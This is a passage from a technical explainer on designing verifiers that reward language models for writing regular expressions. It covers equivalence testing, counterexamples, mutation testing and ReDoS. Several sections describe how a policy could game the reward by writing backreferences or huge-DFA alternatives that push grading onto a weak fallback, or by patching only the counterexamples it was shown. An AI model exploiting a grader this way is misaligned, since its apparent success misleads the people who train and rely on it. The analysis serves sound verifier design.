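The middle test had 1,000 pairs, half of them equivalent. If the score is for recognising equivalent pairs, 0.868 means between 117 and 152 errors. If all the errors were false acceptances, EQ_Reg would have accepted about 30% of the non-equivalent pairs. The score alone doesn't show how many errors were false acceptances and how many were false rejections. Two thirds of the training pairs were equivalent, which may have made the network more likely to accept doubtful pairs.

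A learned judge therefore reintroduces false positives, even though the verifier has a correct reference. Changing one character can give an expression a completely different language while barely changing the text that EQ_Reg takes as input. The errors are also systematic. If the judge scores ten wrong expressions and gives one 0.9 and the rest 0.3, training makes the first more probable, although the exact test would have given all ten 0. Training can also move the generator towards expressions unlike those the judge was trained on, where its scores are least reliable.

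SoftRegex's accuracy shows no sign of this problem. Its generator was small, and its data resembled the judge's training data. A more capable model trained for longer would have more chances to find expressions that the judge wrongly accepts, but Park and colleagues did not test this.

Park and colleagues counted 921 wrong answers from the generator on NL-RX-Turk. They attributed only 296 to the model and the rest to ambiguous or faulty descriptions. (The counts for their four categories add up to 962, so the breakdown is approximate.) For "lines containing 3 or more capital letters", the model's expression required three capitals in a row, while the reference allowed them anywhere. They call this description ambiguous, although the reference's reading seems more natural. When a description does allow two readings, an equivalence reward accepts only the one in the reference, even if the equivalence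 test is exact.

### Poor results on new problems

*Enhancing Language Model with Unit Test Techniques for Efficient Regular Expression Generation* (Mao, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tested SoftRegex on 100 problems collected from sites such as GitHub, Wikipedia and Stack Overflow. SoftRegex solved 15% of them, compared with 92% of the problems in NL-RX-Synth. Mao and colleagues concluded that SoftRegex and Deep-Regex had severely overfitted the public datasets.

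The reward is unlikely to be the main cause. Deep-Regex, which had no equivalence reward, solved only 12 of the new problems. A 13-billion-parameter version of the language model Llama solved 41 after being trained to reproduce the reference expressions in the same public datasets. Even if a reward accurately identifies the right answers for the training descriptions, a model can learn too little from those descriptions to handle other kinds.

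Mao and colleagues scored the new problems with test strings because they considered DFA equivalence inadequate. Their example is a set of three expressions for positive integers:

- `^[1-9]\d*$`
- `^([1-9][0-9]*){1,3}$`
- `^\+?[1-9][0-9]*$`

They write that DFA equivalence fails to recognise these as answers to the same description. But the first two accept the same strings of ordinary digits, so the exact test would treat them as equivalent. The third also accepts +5, so the test correctly reports a difference. Whether an answer should accept +5 depends on the description.

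In their results on KB13, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 passed the test strings for 74.2% of the problems but matched the reference exactly for only 69.0%. Unless the DFA converter failed on some correct answers, at least 5% of the model's answers passed despite being wrong.

### Where the exact test breaks down

The order-number comparison needed only 13 pairs, but some short expressions need an enormous DFA. One family is `(a|b)*a(a|b){n}`, which accepts strings of a's and b's whose (n+1)th letter from the end is an a. With n = 2, the third letter from the end must be an a.

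A DFA reads from left to right, with no information about where the string will end, so it has to keep track of the last n + 1 letters, any of which may turn out to be n places before the end. Suppose two different sequences of n + 1 letters led to the same state. In some position, one has an a and the other has a b. Adding the same letters to both can put that position exactly n places before the end, so the DFA should accept one string and reject the other. It can't, because both strings lead to the same state. Each of the 2ⁿ⁺¹ possible sequences therefore needs its own state.

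With n = 20, the DFA needs 2,097,152 states, while the NFA needs 22. The expression is 16 characters long, the same as the correct order-number regex. Changing 20 to 40 keeps the length the same but raises the number of DFA states to about 2.2 trillion.

A cleverer algorithm can avoid some of these explosions but probably not all of them. *On the computational complexity of JavaScript regex matching* (2026) cites a result by Stockmeyer and Meyer that equivalence of traditional regexes is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the input. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and nobody has found an algorithm for any of them that is fast on all inputs. Repetition counts make checking equivalence even harder. Meyer and Stockmeyer proved in 1972 that it can require exponential memory once the notation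 has an operator that repeats a part twice, as `{2}` does.

Expressions with backreferences can't always be converted to DFAs. A backreference such as `\1` matches another copy of whatever a group matched earlier, so `(.+)\1` accepts any string that consists of the same text twice. No DFA can accept exactly these strings, because it has finitely many states and the first copy can be arbitrarily long. The regex golf answer for prime lengths also uses a backreference. *Formal Verification for JavaScript Regular Expressions* (2025) cites a proof by Freydenberger that equivalence becomes undecidable with backreferences, so no program can give the right verdict on every pair of expressions, however long it runs.

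Lookarounds, which check the text before or after a position without consuming it, are less of a problem. According to *Efficient Matching with Memoization for Regexes with Look-around and Atomic Grouping* (2024), they don't let regexes describe any new languages, but lookahead can make the DFA exponentially larger. An exact equivalence test can support lookarounds in principle, although a simple converter may not.

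### Why a weak fallback invites failures

When the exact test can't handle an answer, the verifier can fall back on a few test strings, so that correct answers don't lose their reward for this reason. But every answer the exact test can't handle, right or wrong, then gets only the verifier's weakest check.

Suppose the verifier for the order-number task falls back to the original six strings when it can't run the exact test. The overgeneral pattern `[A-Z].{5}` fails the exact test, but `[A-Z].{5}|(x)\1` contains a backreference, which a converter limited to regular syntax can't convert. The added alternative matches only `xx`, and the whole expression scores 6/6 on the fallback. If the verifier builds complete DFAs, `[A-Z].{5}|(a|b)*a(a|b){40}` has the same effect without a backreference, because its DFA is too large to build.

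If a policy sometimes writes backreferences, and wrong answers with backreferences pass more often than wrong answers without them, training will make backreferences more common, even without any planning by the policy. No published regex verifier appears to work this way, so this failure is a prediction from how the reward works, not an observed result.

### Safer ways to handle a failed test

The simplest alternative is to give no reward to any answer that the exact test can't handle, so that a model can't gain by making the test fail. But some correct answers would also get no reward. If the two letters of an order number had to be the same, `([A-Z])\1[0-9]{4}` would be correct. Its language is regular despite the backreference, because the group has only 26 possible values, but a converter that doesn't support backreferences would reject it. The prompt should therefore list the allowed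 features.

A designer can also restrict the syntax from the start, as Liu and colleagues did in their experiments on inferring regexes. Their simpler notation has three letters and allows only concatenation, "or" and the star. The extended one has letters, digits and the sign #, and adds the plus and question mark operators. They process the expressions with pyformlang, a Python library for formal languages. Every expression in these notations has a DFA, so equivalence is always decidable.

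Restricting the syntax doesn't by itself keep the DFA small. A length limit helps, because without repetition counts the expression for n = 20 takes 107 characters, and within 50 characters this family reaches only 512 states. But if the notation includes the dot, `.*a` followed by 20 dots takes 23 characters and again needs over two million states. The verifier therefore also needs a limit on the number of states, with no reward for answers that exceed it. Unlike a time limit, a state limit rejects the same answers on any computer.

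For answers in regular syntax, a stronger fallback is to split the equivalence check into two parts. The first part checks whether the answer accepts any string that the reference rejects, which doesn't require a DFA for the answer. The verifier can build the reference's DFA in advance, pair it with the answer's NFA, and search for a string that the NFA accepts and the DFA rejects. For `[A-Z].{5}|(a|b)*a(a|b){40}`, the NFA has about 50 states and the reference's DFA has eight, so there are only about 400 pairs of states to search. This check catches every answer that accepts too much, including those whose DFA would have trillions of states. Limiting repetition counts keeps the NFA from becoming too large.

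The second question is whether the answer rejects any string that the reference accepts. This is harder to check because an NFA rejects a string only if all its routes fail, and following all the routes at once produces the huge DFA. But the verifier only has to follow strings that could still become valid. For the order number, these have at most six characters and no lowercase letters, so the part with the a's and b's never expands.

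If the reference accepts long strings, the second search may still become too large. The verifier can then test the answer on held-out positives generated from the reference. These tests easily catch answers that just list strings, but can miss answers that are slightly too narrow. The only remaining false positives would be such answers, whereas a fallback to six fixed strings also accepts patterns that are too general.

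### Language models as judges of equivalence

A current language model used as the fallback instead of EQ_Reg would probably still misjudge some pairs. *RegexPSPACE* (Jin, Hahn and Han, 2025) tested 11 models on whether pairs of regexes were equivalent. Half the pairs were, so guessing would give 50%. The most accurate model, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b at low reasoning effort, scored 85% without examples in the prompt and 88% with five. At high effort it scored only 63%, mostly because about 35% of its attempts ended without a usable answer, often after endless repetition. Overall, the models tended to err towards "not equivalent", which is the safer error for a verifier.

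In March 2026, the same three researchers, Jin, Hahn and Han, published *A Regex Minimization Benchmark*, which uses a harder task. The model has to rewrite a regex as the shortest equivalent one, which is also PSPACE-complete. The table gives the share of answers equivalent to the original regex, whether or not they were the shortest. The researchers tested 100 short and 100 long expressions, with five examples in each prompt.

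| Model | Short expressions | Long expressions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47% | 2% |
| OpenAI o1 | 98% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 87% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro also found a shortest form for 91% of the short expressions. For the long ones, 87 of its 100 answers were equivalent to the original, though even returning the expression unchanged would have counted as equivalent. In the other 13, it changed the language while trying to shorten the expression. The Gemini version dates from March 2025 and the other two models from 2024, so newer models may do considerably better.

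Neither benchmark measures how models perform on expressions that are too large for the exact test. PSPACE-completeness describes the worst case, and the benchmarks' expressions use only four letters. The researchers checked equivalence by comparing DFAs, so a verifier doesn't need a language model for pairs like these. To measure a model's error rate on pairs too large for the exact test, a designer would have to construct pairs whose correct answer is known in advance. Even then, a policy in training might write different kinds of expressions.

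## Distinguishing strings generated from the model's own mistakes

When the exact test finds that an answer differs from the reference regex, it also finds a distinguishing string, which one of them accepts and the other rejects. A reward of 0 does not include this string, but a program can show it to the model as an example its answer gets wrong and let the model try again. In the order-number task, such strings include A!!!!!, which the overgeneral pattern wrongly accepts, and AB1235, which the enumeration wrongly rejects.

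### A teacher that returns counterexamples

Liu and colleagues call such strings counterexamples and use them in a loop to correct a learner's regex. The learner is a language model, and the teacher is a program that has the target regex. The learner first writes a regex to fit up to eight labelled strings. The teacher then checks whether this regex is equivalent to the target. If it isn't, the teacher returns strings on which the two differ, with the correct labels, which go into the learner's prompt. The loop stops when the learner finds an equivalent regex or after 12 rounds.

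The teacher collects strings on which the target and the learner's regex disagree. Positive counterexamples are strings that the target accepts and the regex rejects, so they show where the regex is too narrow. Negative counterexamples are strings that only the regex accepts, and they show where it is too broad. For each type, the teacher builds an automaton that accepts only those strings, then follows different routes through it to collect varied mistakes, up to 250 per round.

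A run on the order number, starting from the original six strings, could go like this:

| Round | Learner's regex | Counterexample | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enumeration | AB1235 | accept |
| 2 | Overgeneral | A!!!!! | reject |
| 3 | Nested | A1234 | reject |
| 4 | Correct | none exists | |

Each regex in the table fits every string the learner has seen by that round. A fixed test made of the strings seen by the first round would have accepted the first regex and stopped. The teacher instead chooses strings after seeing each regex, to expose that regex's errors.

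Liu and colleagues also measure how far a wrong regex is from the target. They take all strings up to a fixed length that at least one of the two accepts, and calculate the share that only one accepts. By this measure, the overgeneral pattern is 99.997% wrong, although it scores 6/6 on the original test. The pattern `[A-Z].[0-9]{4}` is 73% wrong, and `[A-Z]{2}[0-9]{3}[0-8]`, whose only error is rejecting order numbers that end in 9, is 10% wrong.

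The loop uses prompting, not reinforcement learning, so the model's parameters never change and nothing it learns about one regex carries over to the next. The results below therefore show how well a model can use counterexamples, not what it would learn from a reward based on them.

### Many strings in one counterexample

The overgeneral pattern wrongly accepts about 201 billion strings, so any sample shows only a tiny part of the error. Liu and colleagues deal with this by having the teacher replace several characters with a class if they all lead from one state of the difference automaton to the same next state. Their example, `S[0-9]#run`, stands for ten strings, including S2#run and S8#run.

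For the overgeneral pattern, this method reduces the 201 billion strings to five groups. A caret at the start of a class means "any character except these":

- `[A-Z][^A-Z]....`
- `[A-Z][A-Z][^0-9]...`
- `[A-Z][A-Z][0-9][^0-9]..`
- `[A-Z][A-Z][0-9][0-9][^0-9].`
- `[A-Z][A-Z][0-9][0-9][0-9][^0-9]`

Each group covers strings that first break the rule at a particular position. The string A!!!!! belongs to the first group, which contains 73% of the wrong strings. Only about one in 3,500 belongs to the last group, so a uniform random sample would rarely include a string like AB123x, which is wrong only in its last character. The grouped version gives both groups equal space in the prompt. It also makes the answer easier to see, because excluding all five groups from the overgeneral pattern leaves exactly the order numbers.

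A star in a regex creates a loop in the automaton, which would produce endless groups, so the teacher lists only routes that never visit a state twice. This restriction can't hide a difference completely, because cutting the loops out of any accepting route still leaves an accepting route. However, the teacher also limits how many routes it explores.

The method's rule for scoring groups of strings could let a wrong regex pass an intermediate check. A regex accepts a group only if it accepts every string in the group. Taken literally, this means a regex would count as rejecting a negative group even if it excluded only one of the group's strings. The wrong regex would still fail the exact equivalence test, which decides the final result.

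### How much the counterexamples helped

Liu and colleagues tested the loop on two sets of regexes. One uses the simple notation described earlier. The other, adapted from KB13, uses an extended notation that also allows repetition counts and the operators "and" and "not". The researchers graded each target by the number of states in its smallest DFA, from three to nine, and by how deeply its repetition signs are nested. For example, `(ab)*` has depth 1 and `((ab)*c)*` has depth 2. Nesting depth predicted difficulty better than the number of states did.

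The main experiment used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. In the comparison condition, the model received random labelled strings instead of counterexamples, starting with three and rising to as many as 3,000. The table gives the share of runs that ended with an equivalent regex. Both right-hand columns use grouped counterexamples.

| Set and nesting depth | Random strings | Counterexamples | Counterexamples with reflection and repair |
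|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, 1 | 50.8% | 92.1% | 100% |
| Simple, 3 | 27.0% | 61.9% | 77.8% |
| Simple, 4 | 3.2% | 23.8% | 38.1% |
| Extended, 1 | 66.7% | 77.8% | 84.1% |
| Extended, 2 | 38.9% | 68.5% | 74.1% |

The paper's main results are the rises from 3.2% to 38.1% and from 38.9% to 74.1% on the hardest groups. These compare the first column with the last, which differ in more than the choice of strings. The middle column shows that counterexamples alone account for most of the improvement. On the simple set at depth 4, counterexamples raised the number of successful runs from 2 to 15 out of 63, and reflection and repair raised it to 24. A larger supply of strings doesn't explain the gain from counterexamples, since a run could collect at most 2,758 of them, though each could stand for a whole group of strings.

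In reflection, the model explains its regex in one to three sentences and sees this explanation again next to the new counterexamples. Repair is a smaller loop inside each round. A program checks whether the new regex compiles and fits all the strings collected so far. If it doesn't, the model gets the errors back and can try again, up to a total of three attempts. According to the printed algorithm, the teacher also tests every attempt for equivalence, so a full run can submit 36 expressions instead of 12. Some of the extra successes may come simply from more chances.

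Writing more candidates didn't help when the program kept the one that best fit the known strings. In one variant without the full workflow, the model wrote ten expressions each round. At depths 1 to 3, this variant solved 81.0%, 61.9% and 61.9% of the simple set, compared with 85.7%, 71.4% and 61.9% for a single expression per round. When several candidates fit every string seen so far, the program can't use fit to pick out the right one.

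Grouping made a large difference on some tasks. With the full workflow, switching from individual strings to groups raised success on the simple set from 47.6% to 85.7% at depth 2 and from 52.4% to 76.2% at depth 3. On the extended set at depth 2, success rose from 61.1% to 77.8%. These comparisons used only one run per regex, but the simple set's gain at depth 2 was eight of 21 expressions, which is hard to attribute to chance.

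The stronger model depended less on the feedback. At depth 3 of the simple set, GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning effort solved 75.0% with random strings and 85.7% with the full loop, while gpt-oss-120b went from 19.0% to 76.2%. The models still differed on the harder group, where GPT-5.4 solved 85.7% at depth 4 with the full loop and gpt-oss-120b solved 38.1%.

### Dropping the request for simpler expressions

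The learner's prompt normally includes a block of constraints calling for simpler, more general expressions. For the simple set, the block also limits expressions to 60 characters and four levels of nested stars. When Liu and colleagues removed this block from the full workflow, success fell from 76.2% to 71.4% at depth 3 but stayed at 100% at depth 1 and 85.7% at depth 2.

Each of these figures comes from 21 runs, so the drop at depth 3 amounts to a single expression. On the extended set, when the block was removed, one fewer expression succeeded at depth 1 and one more at depth 2, where success rose from 77.8% to 83.3%. The experiment found no reliable effect in either direction.

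Liu and colleagues attribute this to models' tendency, mentioned earlier, to write overly specific expressions mainly when they have few strings. Removing the block made such expressions more common in the early rounds, but varied counterexamples then pushed the model towards general patterns. The negative counterexamples also rule out the overly broad patterns that a preference for short expressions would encourage.

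The test didn't remove all pressure towards simplicity, because the rest of the prompt still asked for "a concise regex" and recommended compact forms. It is also weak evidence about length penalties in training, which change the answers the model learns to write. But it suggests that a designer who can generate good counterexamples has less need to prefer short answers.

### Strings made by changing the regex

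The teacher needs a target regex, which many tasks don't have. Liu and colleagues note that a teacher could instead check an answer against known properties or test cases. Another approach is to start from the answer and look for strings that would reveal common mistakes.

In *Fault-based test generation for regular expressions by mutation*, Arcaini, Gargantini and Riccobene describe MutRex, a tool that makes small changes to a regex to produce variants called mutants. It makes 14 kinds of change, each based on a mistake programmers make, such as using the wrong case, setting a range one character too wide, or choosing the wrong repetition count. For each mutant, the tool converts the mutant and the original to automata and picks a string that only one of them accepts. If no such string exists, the two are equivalent and the tool skips the mutant.

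A distinguishing string separates two expressions but doesn't show which of them is right. For example, one mutant of the overgeneral pattern `[A-Z].{5}` puts a backslash before the dot, so that the dot matches only a literal full stop. The tool might choose `Kq!7%z`, which the original accepts and the mutant rejects. The tool can't detect that the original is wrong, though someone who knows what an order number looks like can.

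The method also assumes that the regex is already close to correct, but an enumeration is not. None of the 14 changes turns the final 4 of AB1234 into "any digit". One turns it into "any character except 4", but the tool would then produce a valid order number missing from the list only if it happened to pick another digit.

Arcaini and colleagues tested MutRex on 170 regexes from books, websites and Python projects. They measured each set of test strings by its mutation score, the share of non-equivalent mutants that at least one string exposes. With a limit of five seconds per regex, MutRex averaged about 99%. EGRET averaged 59.6%, and Generex, which produced random matching strings, averaged 57.8%. EGRET, which Larson and Kirk (2016) presented in *Generating Evil Test Strings for Regular Expressions*, makes near misses by taking strings that the regex accepts and systematically changing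 the number of repetitions or the character chosen from a class.

The comparison favours MutRex, because the score counts only the kinds of mistake that MutRex looks for. MutRex also produced no strings in about 19% of attempts, whereas EGRET always produced some. MutRex's average score of 99% must leave out those failures, since counting them as zero would lower it to about 80%.

Generex's score is simpler to explain, because Generex generates only strings that the original expression matches. About 38% of the non-equivalent mutants accept everything the original accepts and more, so only a string that the original rejects can expose them. Over the whole collection, a tool limited to matching strings could expose at most 62% of the non-equivalent mutants.

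A verifier that does have a reference can apply the same changes to the reference. Arcaini and colleagues mention this use, in which the strings test another implementation of a regex known to be correct. Three mutants of `[A-Z]{2}[0-9]{4}` are enough to expose the three wrong answers to the order-number task:

| Mutant | Distinguishing string | Correct verdict | Wrong answer exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
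| `[A-Z]{2,}[0-9]{4}` | ABC1234 | reject | nested |
| `[A-Z]{2}[/-9]{4}` | AB12/4 | reject | overgeneral |
| `[A-Z]{2}[0-8]{4}` | CD5679 | accept | enumeration |

The first mutant allows two or more capitals. The second extends the digit range by one character to include the slash, and the third leaves out the 9. Generating these strings doesn't require an automaton for the model's answer, so they would make a better fallback than six fixed ones when an answer contains a backreference or its DFA is too large.

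### Strings shown to a person

Without a reference, a person can decide which strings the regex should accept. *Interactive Testing and Repairing of Regular Expressions* (2018), by the same three researchers, is based on the observation that developers who struggle to write a regex can still easily judge whether it should accept a given string.

In *Interactive Program Synthesis by Augmented Examples*, Zhang, Lowmanstone and colleagues (2020) tested how much generated strings help people. Their program, REGAE, searches for regexes that fit a user's examples, then generates more strings. It makes familiar strings by replacing one character of an existing example. It makes corner cases by walking through the regex's automaton, and the automaton for all the strings the regex rejects, until it has used every transition in each. When the user can't decide between two candidates, REGAE shows strings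 that only one of them accepts. For example, a phone number pattern that allows any number of plus signs accepts `++91`, but one with a single optional plus sign rejects it.

Twelve computer science students each attempted one task with these features and another without them. All twelve found a correct regex with the features, compared with four without. The average time fell from 12.5 to 7.3 minutes, counting unfinished tasks as 15 minutes. The students' confidence in their results rose from 3.5 to 7 on a seven-point scale.

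The generated strings account for only part of the improvement. The full version also let users mark part of an example as literal or as a general class such as "any digit". All twelve participants used this feature, and seven added generated strings to their examples as counterexamples. Zhang and colleagues measured completed tasks rather than the share of faults that the strings exposed, so their results can't be compared directly with the mutation scores.

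People can't label strings for every answer in a training run. In its most economical mode, MutRex produced about 39 strings per regex, so 1,000 prompts with eight answers each would need over 300,000 judgments. A designer could reduce this work by asking people only about strings on which the answers disagree. If a group of eight passing answers contains both the correct expression and the overgeneral pattern, asking whether A!!!!! should match separates them. This fails when all eight answers share the same mistake, because then there is no disagreement to ask about.

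### Hidden strings, fresh strings and better questions

A counterexample that the model has seen is a weak test of its next answer. After seeing A!!!!!, a model could correct the rule, or it could just add an exception:

`(?!A!!!!!$)[A-Z].{5}`

This patch rejects A!!!!! and still passes the original six tests, but it accepts B!!!!! and billions of other wrong strings. It would not count as a success in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, because success there depends on the exact test. If a training reward depended only on the strings shown so far, the patch would earn the full reward. The reward should therefore be based on different strings from the ones the policy receives as feedback.

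Hiding a fixed set of strings isn't enough either, because a wrong answer that passes it once will always pass it. Drawing new strings each time avoids this, and a few are often enough. The overgeneral pattern passes three random near misses of AB1234, each made by replacing one character, only 0.3% of the time. Radanne and Thiemann (2018) built generators that could supply such tests by producing both matching and non-matching strings from a known regex. The verifier should draw a new set for each group of answers and test them all on it, so that no answer gets a higher reward than another because its test was easier.

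Nobody appears to have measured how much hiding or renewing test strings helps in reinforcement learning for regexes. A finite sample prepared without looking at the answer can still miss an error like the added alternative `x{7}` from the first section. The teacher would find that error at once, because the answer and the correct regex would differ only on xxxxxxx. If the exact test can run, the reward doesn't need a sample, and counterexamples are useful only as feedback.

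Distinguishing strings can also improve the question before the model answers it. In Reasoning Core's printed example, 186 ranges of the form `[x-y]+` fit the fifteen strings, but only `[9-a]+` is right. Moving either end of the correct range up or down by one character gives four mutants, and the shortest strings that distinguish them from it are 8, 9, a and b. If the prompt also listed 9 and a as positives and 8 and b as negatives, `[9-a]+` would be the only one of the 186 ranges left. The pattern `.*[A-Z]` would fail too, because it rejects 9. Adding the empty string as a negative would rule out another mutant, `[9-a]*`, which replaces the plus sign with a star. Expressions of other forms could still fit all twenty strings, but the model would have the evidence it needs to choose the right range.

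## Slow patterns in regexes written by language models

A distinguishing string can expose any error in what a regex accepts, but not slowness. The patterns `([A-Z]+)+` and `[A-Z]+` accept exactly the same strings, so no string can distinguish them. But some matching software can take hours to reject a string with the first pattern and reject the same string immediately with the second. If outsiders can send such strings to a running service that uses the slow pattern, the pattern is a security vulnerability called regular expression denial of service, or ReDoS.

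### How backtracking multiplies the work

An engine is the program that runs a regex on a string. Most engines follow one of two designs, according to *SoK*, a survey of ReDoS research by Bhuiyan, Çakar and colleagues (2024). A backtracking engine tries one way of matching at a time and goes back to its last open choice when that fails. The other design follows all the ways at once, so for a fixed pattern its running time grows only in proportion to the length of the string. JavaScript, Java and Python have all used backtracking.

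The nested expression `([A-Z]+)+[0-9]{4}` shows what can go wrong. On AB12, one of the original negatives, a backtracking engine goes through these steps:

1. The inner plus takes as many capitals as it can, which is AB. The next character is not a capital, so no second group can start. The engine moves on to the four digits, finds only two, and fails.
2. It goes back and shortens the first group to A. The outer plus can now start a second group, which takes B. The digits fail in the same place as before.
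3. It drops the second group and tries to match the digits directly after A, where it finds B. No choices remain, so it rejects the string.

The engine has tried AB both as one group of two letters and as two groups of one. Three letters can be divided in four ways: ABC, AB-C, A-BC and A-B-C. A run of n letters has n − 1 gaps, and each gap may or may not separate two groups, so there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ divisions. For 30 letters that is 536,870,912. The engine may try them all, although they all fail for the same reason. It also tries to match the digits after groups that cover only the start of the run, as in step 3, which brings the total to 2ⁿ − 1 attempts.

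A string that matches causes no delay, because the engine stops at its first success. For example, thirty capitals followed by four digits match immediately. Only a rejected string with a long run of capitals is slow, and none of the six test strings is of this kind. Strings one edit away from AB1234 don't reveal the problem either, since they have at most three capitals in a row.

### Exponential and polynomial growth

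Kordonsky, Levi and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of slowdown in a web application generated by the language model Grok. The application's search page turned whatever a user typed into a regex, so the researchers, not the model, wrote the slow pattern. They withheld the pattern but published how long it took to test a run of a's followed by an exclamation mark.

| Input length | Time (ms) | Increase over the previous row |
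|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.07 | |
| 15 | 0.24 | 3-fold |
| 20 | 6.54 | 27-fold |
| 25 | 208.26 | 32-fold |
| 30 | 6,655 | 32-fold |

From length 20 on, adding five letters multiplies the time by about 32, or 2⁵, so each letter roughly doubles it. At that rate, 40 letters would take almost two hours and 50 letters about 81 days. A grader that tested only strings of at most 15 characters would not detect the slowdown.

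The number of attempts grows much more slowly when two loops are side by side than when one is inside the other. In `[A-Z]+[A-Z]+[0-9]{4}`, the engine can choose only where each loop ends. The table shows how many times an engine without shortcuts tries to match the digits when a run of capitals has no digits after it.

| Capitals in the run | `[A-Z]+[0-9]{4}` | `[A-Z]+[A-Z]+[0-9]{4}` | `([A-Z]+)+[0-9]{4}` |
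|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 10 | 10 | 45 | 1,023 |
| 30 | 30 | 435 | 1,073,741,823 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 499,500 | a number with 302 digits |

The third column grows polynomially, as n(n − 1)/2, and the last grows exponentially. More generally, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) explain in *PUFFERDOS* that k neighbouring loops that can match the same n characters give the engine on the order of nᵏ⁻¹ ways to split them.

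Polynomial growth is often harmless in practice. Xu and colleagues note that some tools need strings of 100,000 to a million characters to cause a ten-second delay, while web servers such as nginx limit a request's headers to 8 KB. But slow regexes can cause serious failures even without an attacker. One took Stack Overflow offline for 34 minutes in 2016, and another caused a 27-minute outage at the internet company Cloudflare in 2019.

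### What a reward for correctness does to slow patterns

The exact equivalence test ignores speed, so an answer to the order-number task can earn the full reward and still be slow:

`(?=([A-Z]+)+[0-9]{4})[A-Z]{2}[0-9]{4}`

The part in the outer parentheses is a lookahead, so it consumes no text, and the rest is the correct expression. Every valid order number passes the lookahead, so the whole regex matches exactly the right strings. On a run of 30 capitals, however, a backtracking engine makes a billion attempts inside the lookahead.

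A model can earn a reward by listing the positive strings when it has failed to find the rule, but it earns nothing extra for a superfluous plus sign that creates a nested loop, and a length penalty counts against it. A reward that ignores speed should therefore leave nested loops about as common as they were before training.

Polynomial patterns are different, because they can be shorter than the fast alternative. Suppose the task is to accept any string that contains a capital and, somewhere after it, a digit. Two correct answers, for strings without line breaks, are:

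- `.*[A-Z].*[0-9].*`
- `[^A-Z]*[A-Z][^0-9]*[0-9].*`

The first regex has 16 characters and takes quadratic time on a long run of capitals, because `[A-Z]` could match any capital in the run. The second has 26 characters and takes linear time, because only the first capital can match there. A length penalty would push a policy towards the shorter, slower regex. This prediction is based on the form of the reward, not on a training experiment.

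### How often models write slow patterns

*Re(gEx|DoS)Eval* (Siddiq, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) was the first benchmark to measure slowness in generated regexes, but the models it tested are now old. Its 762 tasks come from RegExLib, a public library of user-contributed regexes. The researchers wrote extra test strings until most tasks had at least 13 that should match and 12 that should not. Each model wrote ten regexes per task. Two detectors, ReScue and ReDoSHunter, then tried to generate a string that would make each regex slow.

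For GPT-3.5-Turbo, ReDoSHunter flagged 3.2% to 3.5% of the regexes, depending on the wording of the prompt, and ReScue flagged 0.2% to 0.3%. For T5, a small model that the researchers had trained on the KB13 descriptions, ReDoSHunter flagged 44% to 48% and ReScue at most 0.2%. About 60% of T5's regexes did not compile in Python. Since this share and ReDoSHunter's add up to more than 100%, ReDoSHunter must have flagged some regexes that Python could not run.

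The benchmark scores correctness and slowness separately, so it doesn't show how many regexes pass every test and are still slow, which is the important number for a verifier. *Understanding Regular Expression Denial of Service (ReDoS)*, a companion study by Siddiq, Zhang and Santos, covered 274,320 regexes from three models and found that the vulnerable ones mainly had polynomial worst-case matching times.

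The vulnerable share was higher among regexes from real conversations. In *WildCode Revisited*, Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues (2025) extracted the code from conversations with ChatGPT between April 2023 and May 2024, when it ran on versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They found 1,203 regexes, mostly in Python, ran four detectors on them, and counted 354 (29.4%) as vulnerable.

That percentage is hard to interpret because Khanmohammadi and colleagues don't explain, in their account of the analysis, how they combined the four detectors' verdicts. The total can't be the number of regexes that at least one detector flagged, since SafeRegex flagged 568 by itself. They also warn that the figure probably overstates the danger. A slow regex does no harm if no outsider controls its input, if the engine does not backtrack, or if the program stops the match after a time limit.

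None of ChatGPT's replies in the collection warned that a regex might be slow. Only two of the English conversations mentioned ReDoS, and neither was about writing secure code. In an earlier study, some of the same researchers found that ReDoS was one of a few faults ChatGPT failed to identify even when they asked about it directly. These results are for models from 2023 and 2024, so they are weak evidence of whether a current model would spot the fault.

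There is some evidence that the problem persists in newer models. Kordonsky and colleagues generated 1,050 web applications with six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus, and ran two code scanners on them. ReDoS was among the faults that recurred often enough to be included in their analysis. They checked a sample of the warnings by hand and found that 82% of one scanner's and 74% of the other's were correct. The study doesn't measure what share of the models' regexes are slow.

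### Checking a pattern for ambiguity

A verifier can look for slow patterns without running them, by checking for ambiguity. A regex is ambiguous if it can match some string in more than one way. The danger comes from infinite ambiguity, in which the number of ways keeps growing with the length of the string. *Improving Developers' Understanding of Regex Denial of Service Tools through Anti-Patterns* (Hassan, Aamir and colleagues, 2022) points out that not all ambiguity is dangerous. For example, `\w|\d` can match a digit in two ways, because `\w` also covers digits, but never in more than two.

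Infinite ambiguity can be recognised from the loops in the NFA, the machine with several possible paths described in the earlier section on equivalence. The ambiguity grows exponentially if some state has two different loops that read the same text. In the nested expression, another capital can either extend the current group or start a new one, and both paths lead back to the same state. The ambiguity grows polynomially if two states each have a loop that reads the same text, and that text also leads from the first state to the second. In `[A-Z]+[A-Z]+`, the machine can read a capital by staying in the first loop, moving from the first to the second, or staying in the second.

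Hassan and colleagues turned this theory into simple rules that programmers can apply by eye. On 209,188 real regexes, the rules detected 99% of the infinitely ambiguous ones, and 100% of their warnings were correct. An older set of rules detected 87%, and half of its warnings were wrong. These scores don't measure how slowly the regexes run.

An infinitely ambiguous regex is not always slow. `([A-Z]+)+.*` is infinitely ambiguous, but it never causes a delay on strings without line breaks, because the final `.*` accepts whatever follows and the first attempt succeeds. A verifier that rejected all infinite ambiguity would reject this expression too. A regex with finite ambiguity can also be slow, since the number of possible matches may be enormous. In `([A-Z]?){30}[0-9]{4}`, a run of 15 capitals can fill 15 of the 30 optional places in about 155 million ways. A verifier that relies on an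 ambiguity check therefore also needs a limit on repetition counts.

### Generating strings that make a pattern slow

Another kind of detector generates a string and measures how long the match takes. Such strings usually have three parts: a beginning that leads the engine to the ambiguous part of the pattern, a piece of text repeated many times, and an ending that makes the match fail. The nested expression needs no special beginning, so thirty A's followed by an exclamation mark are enough.

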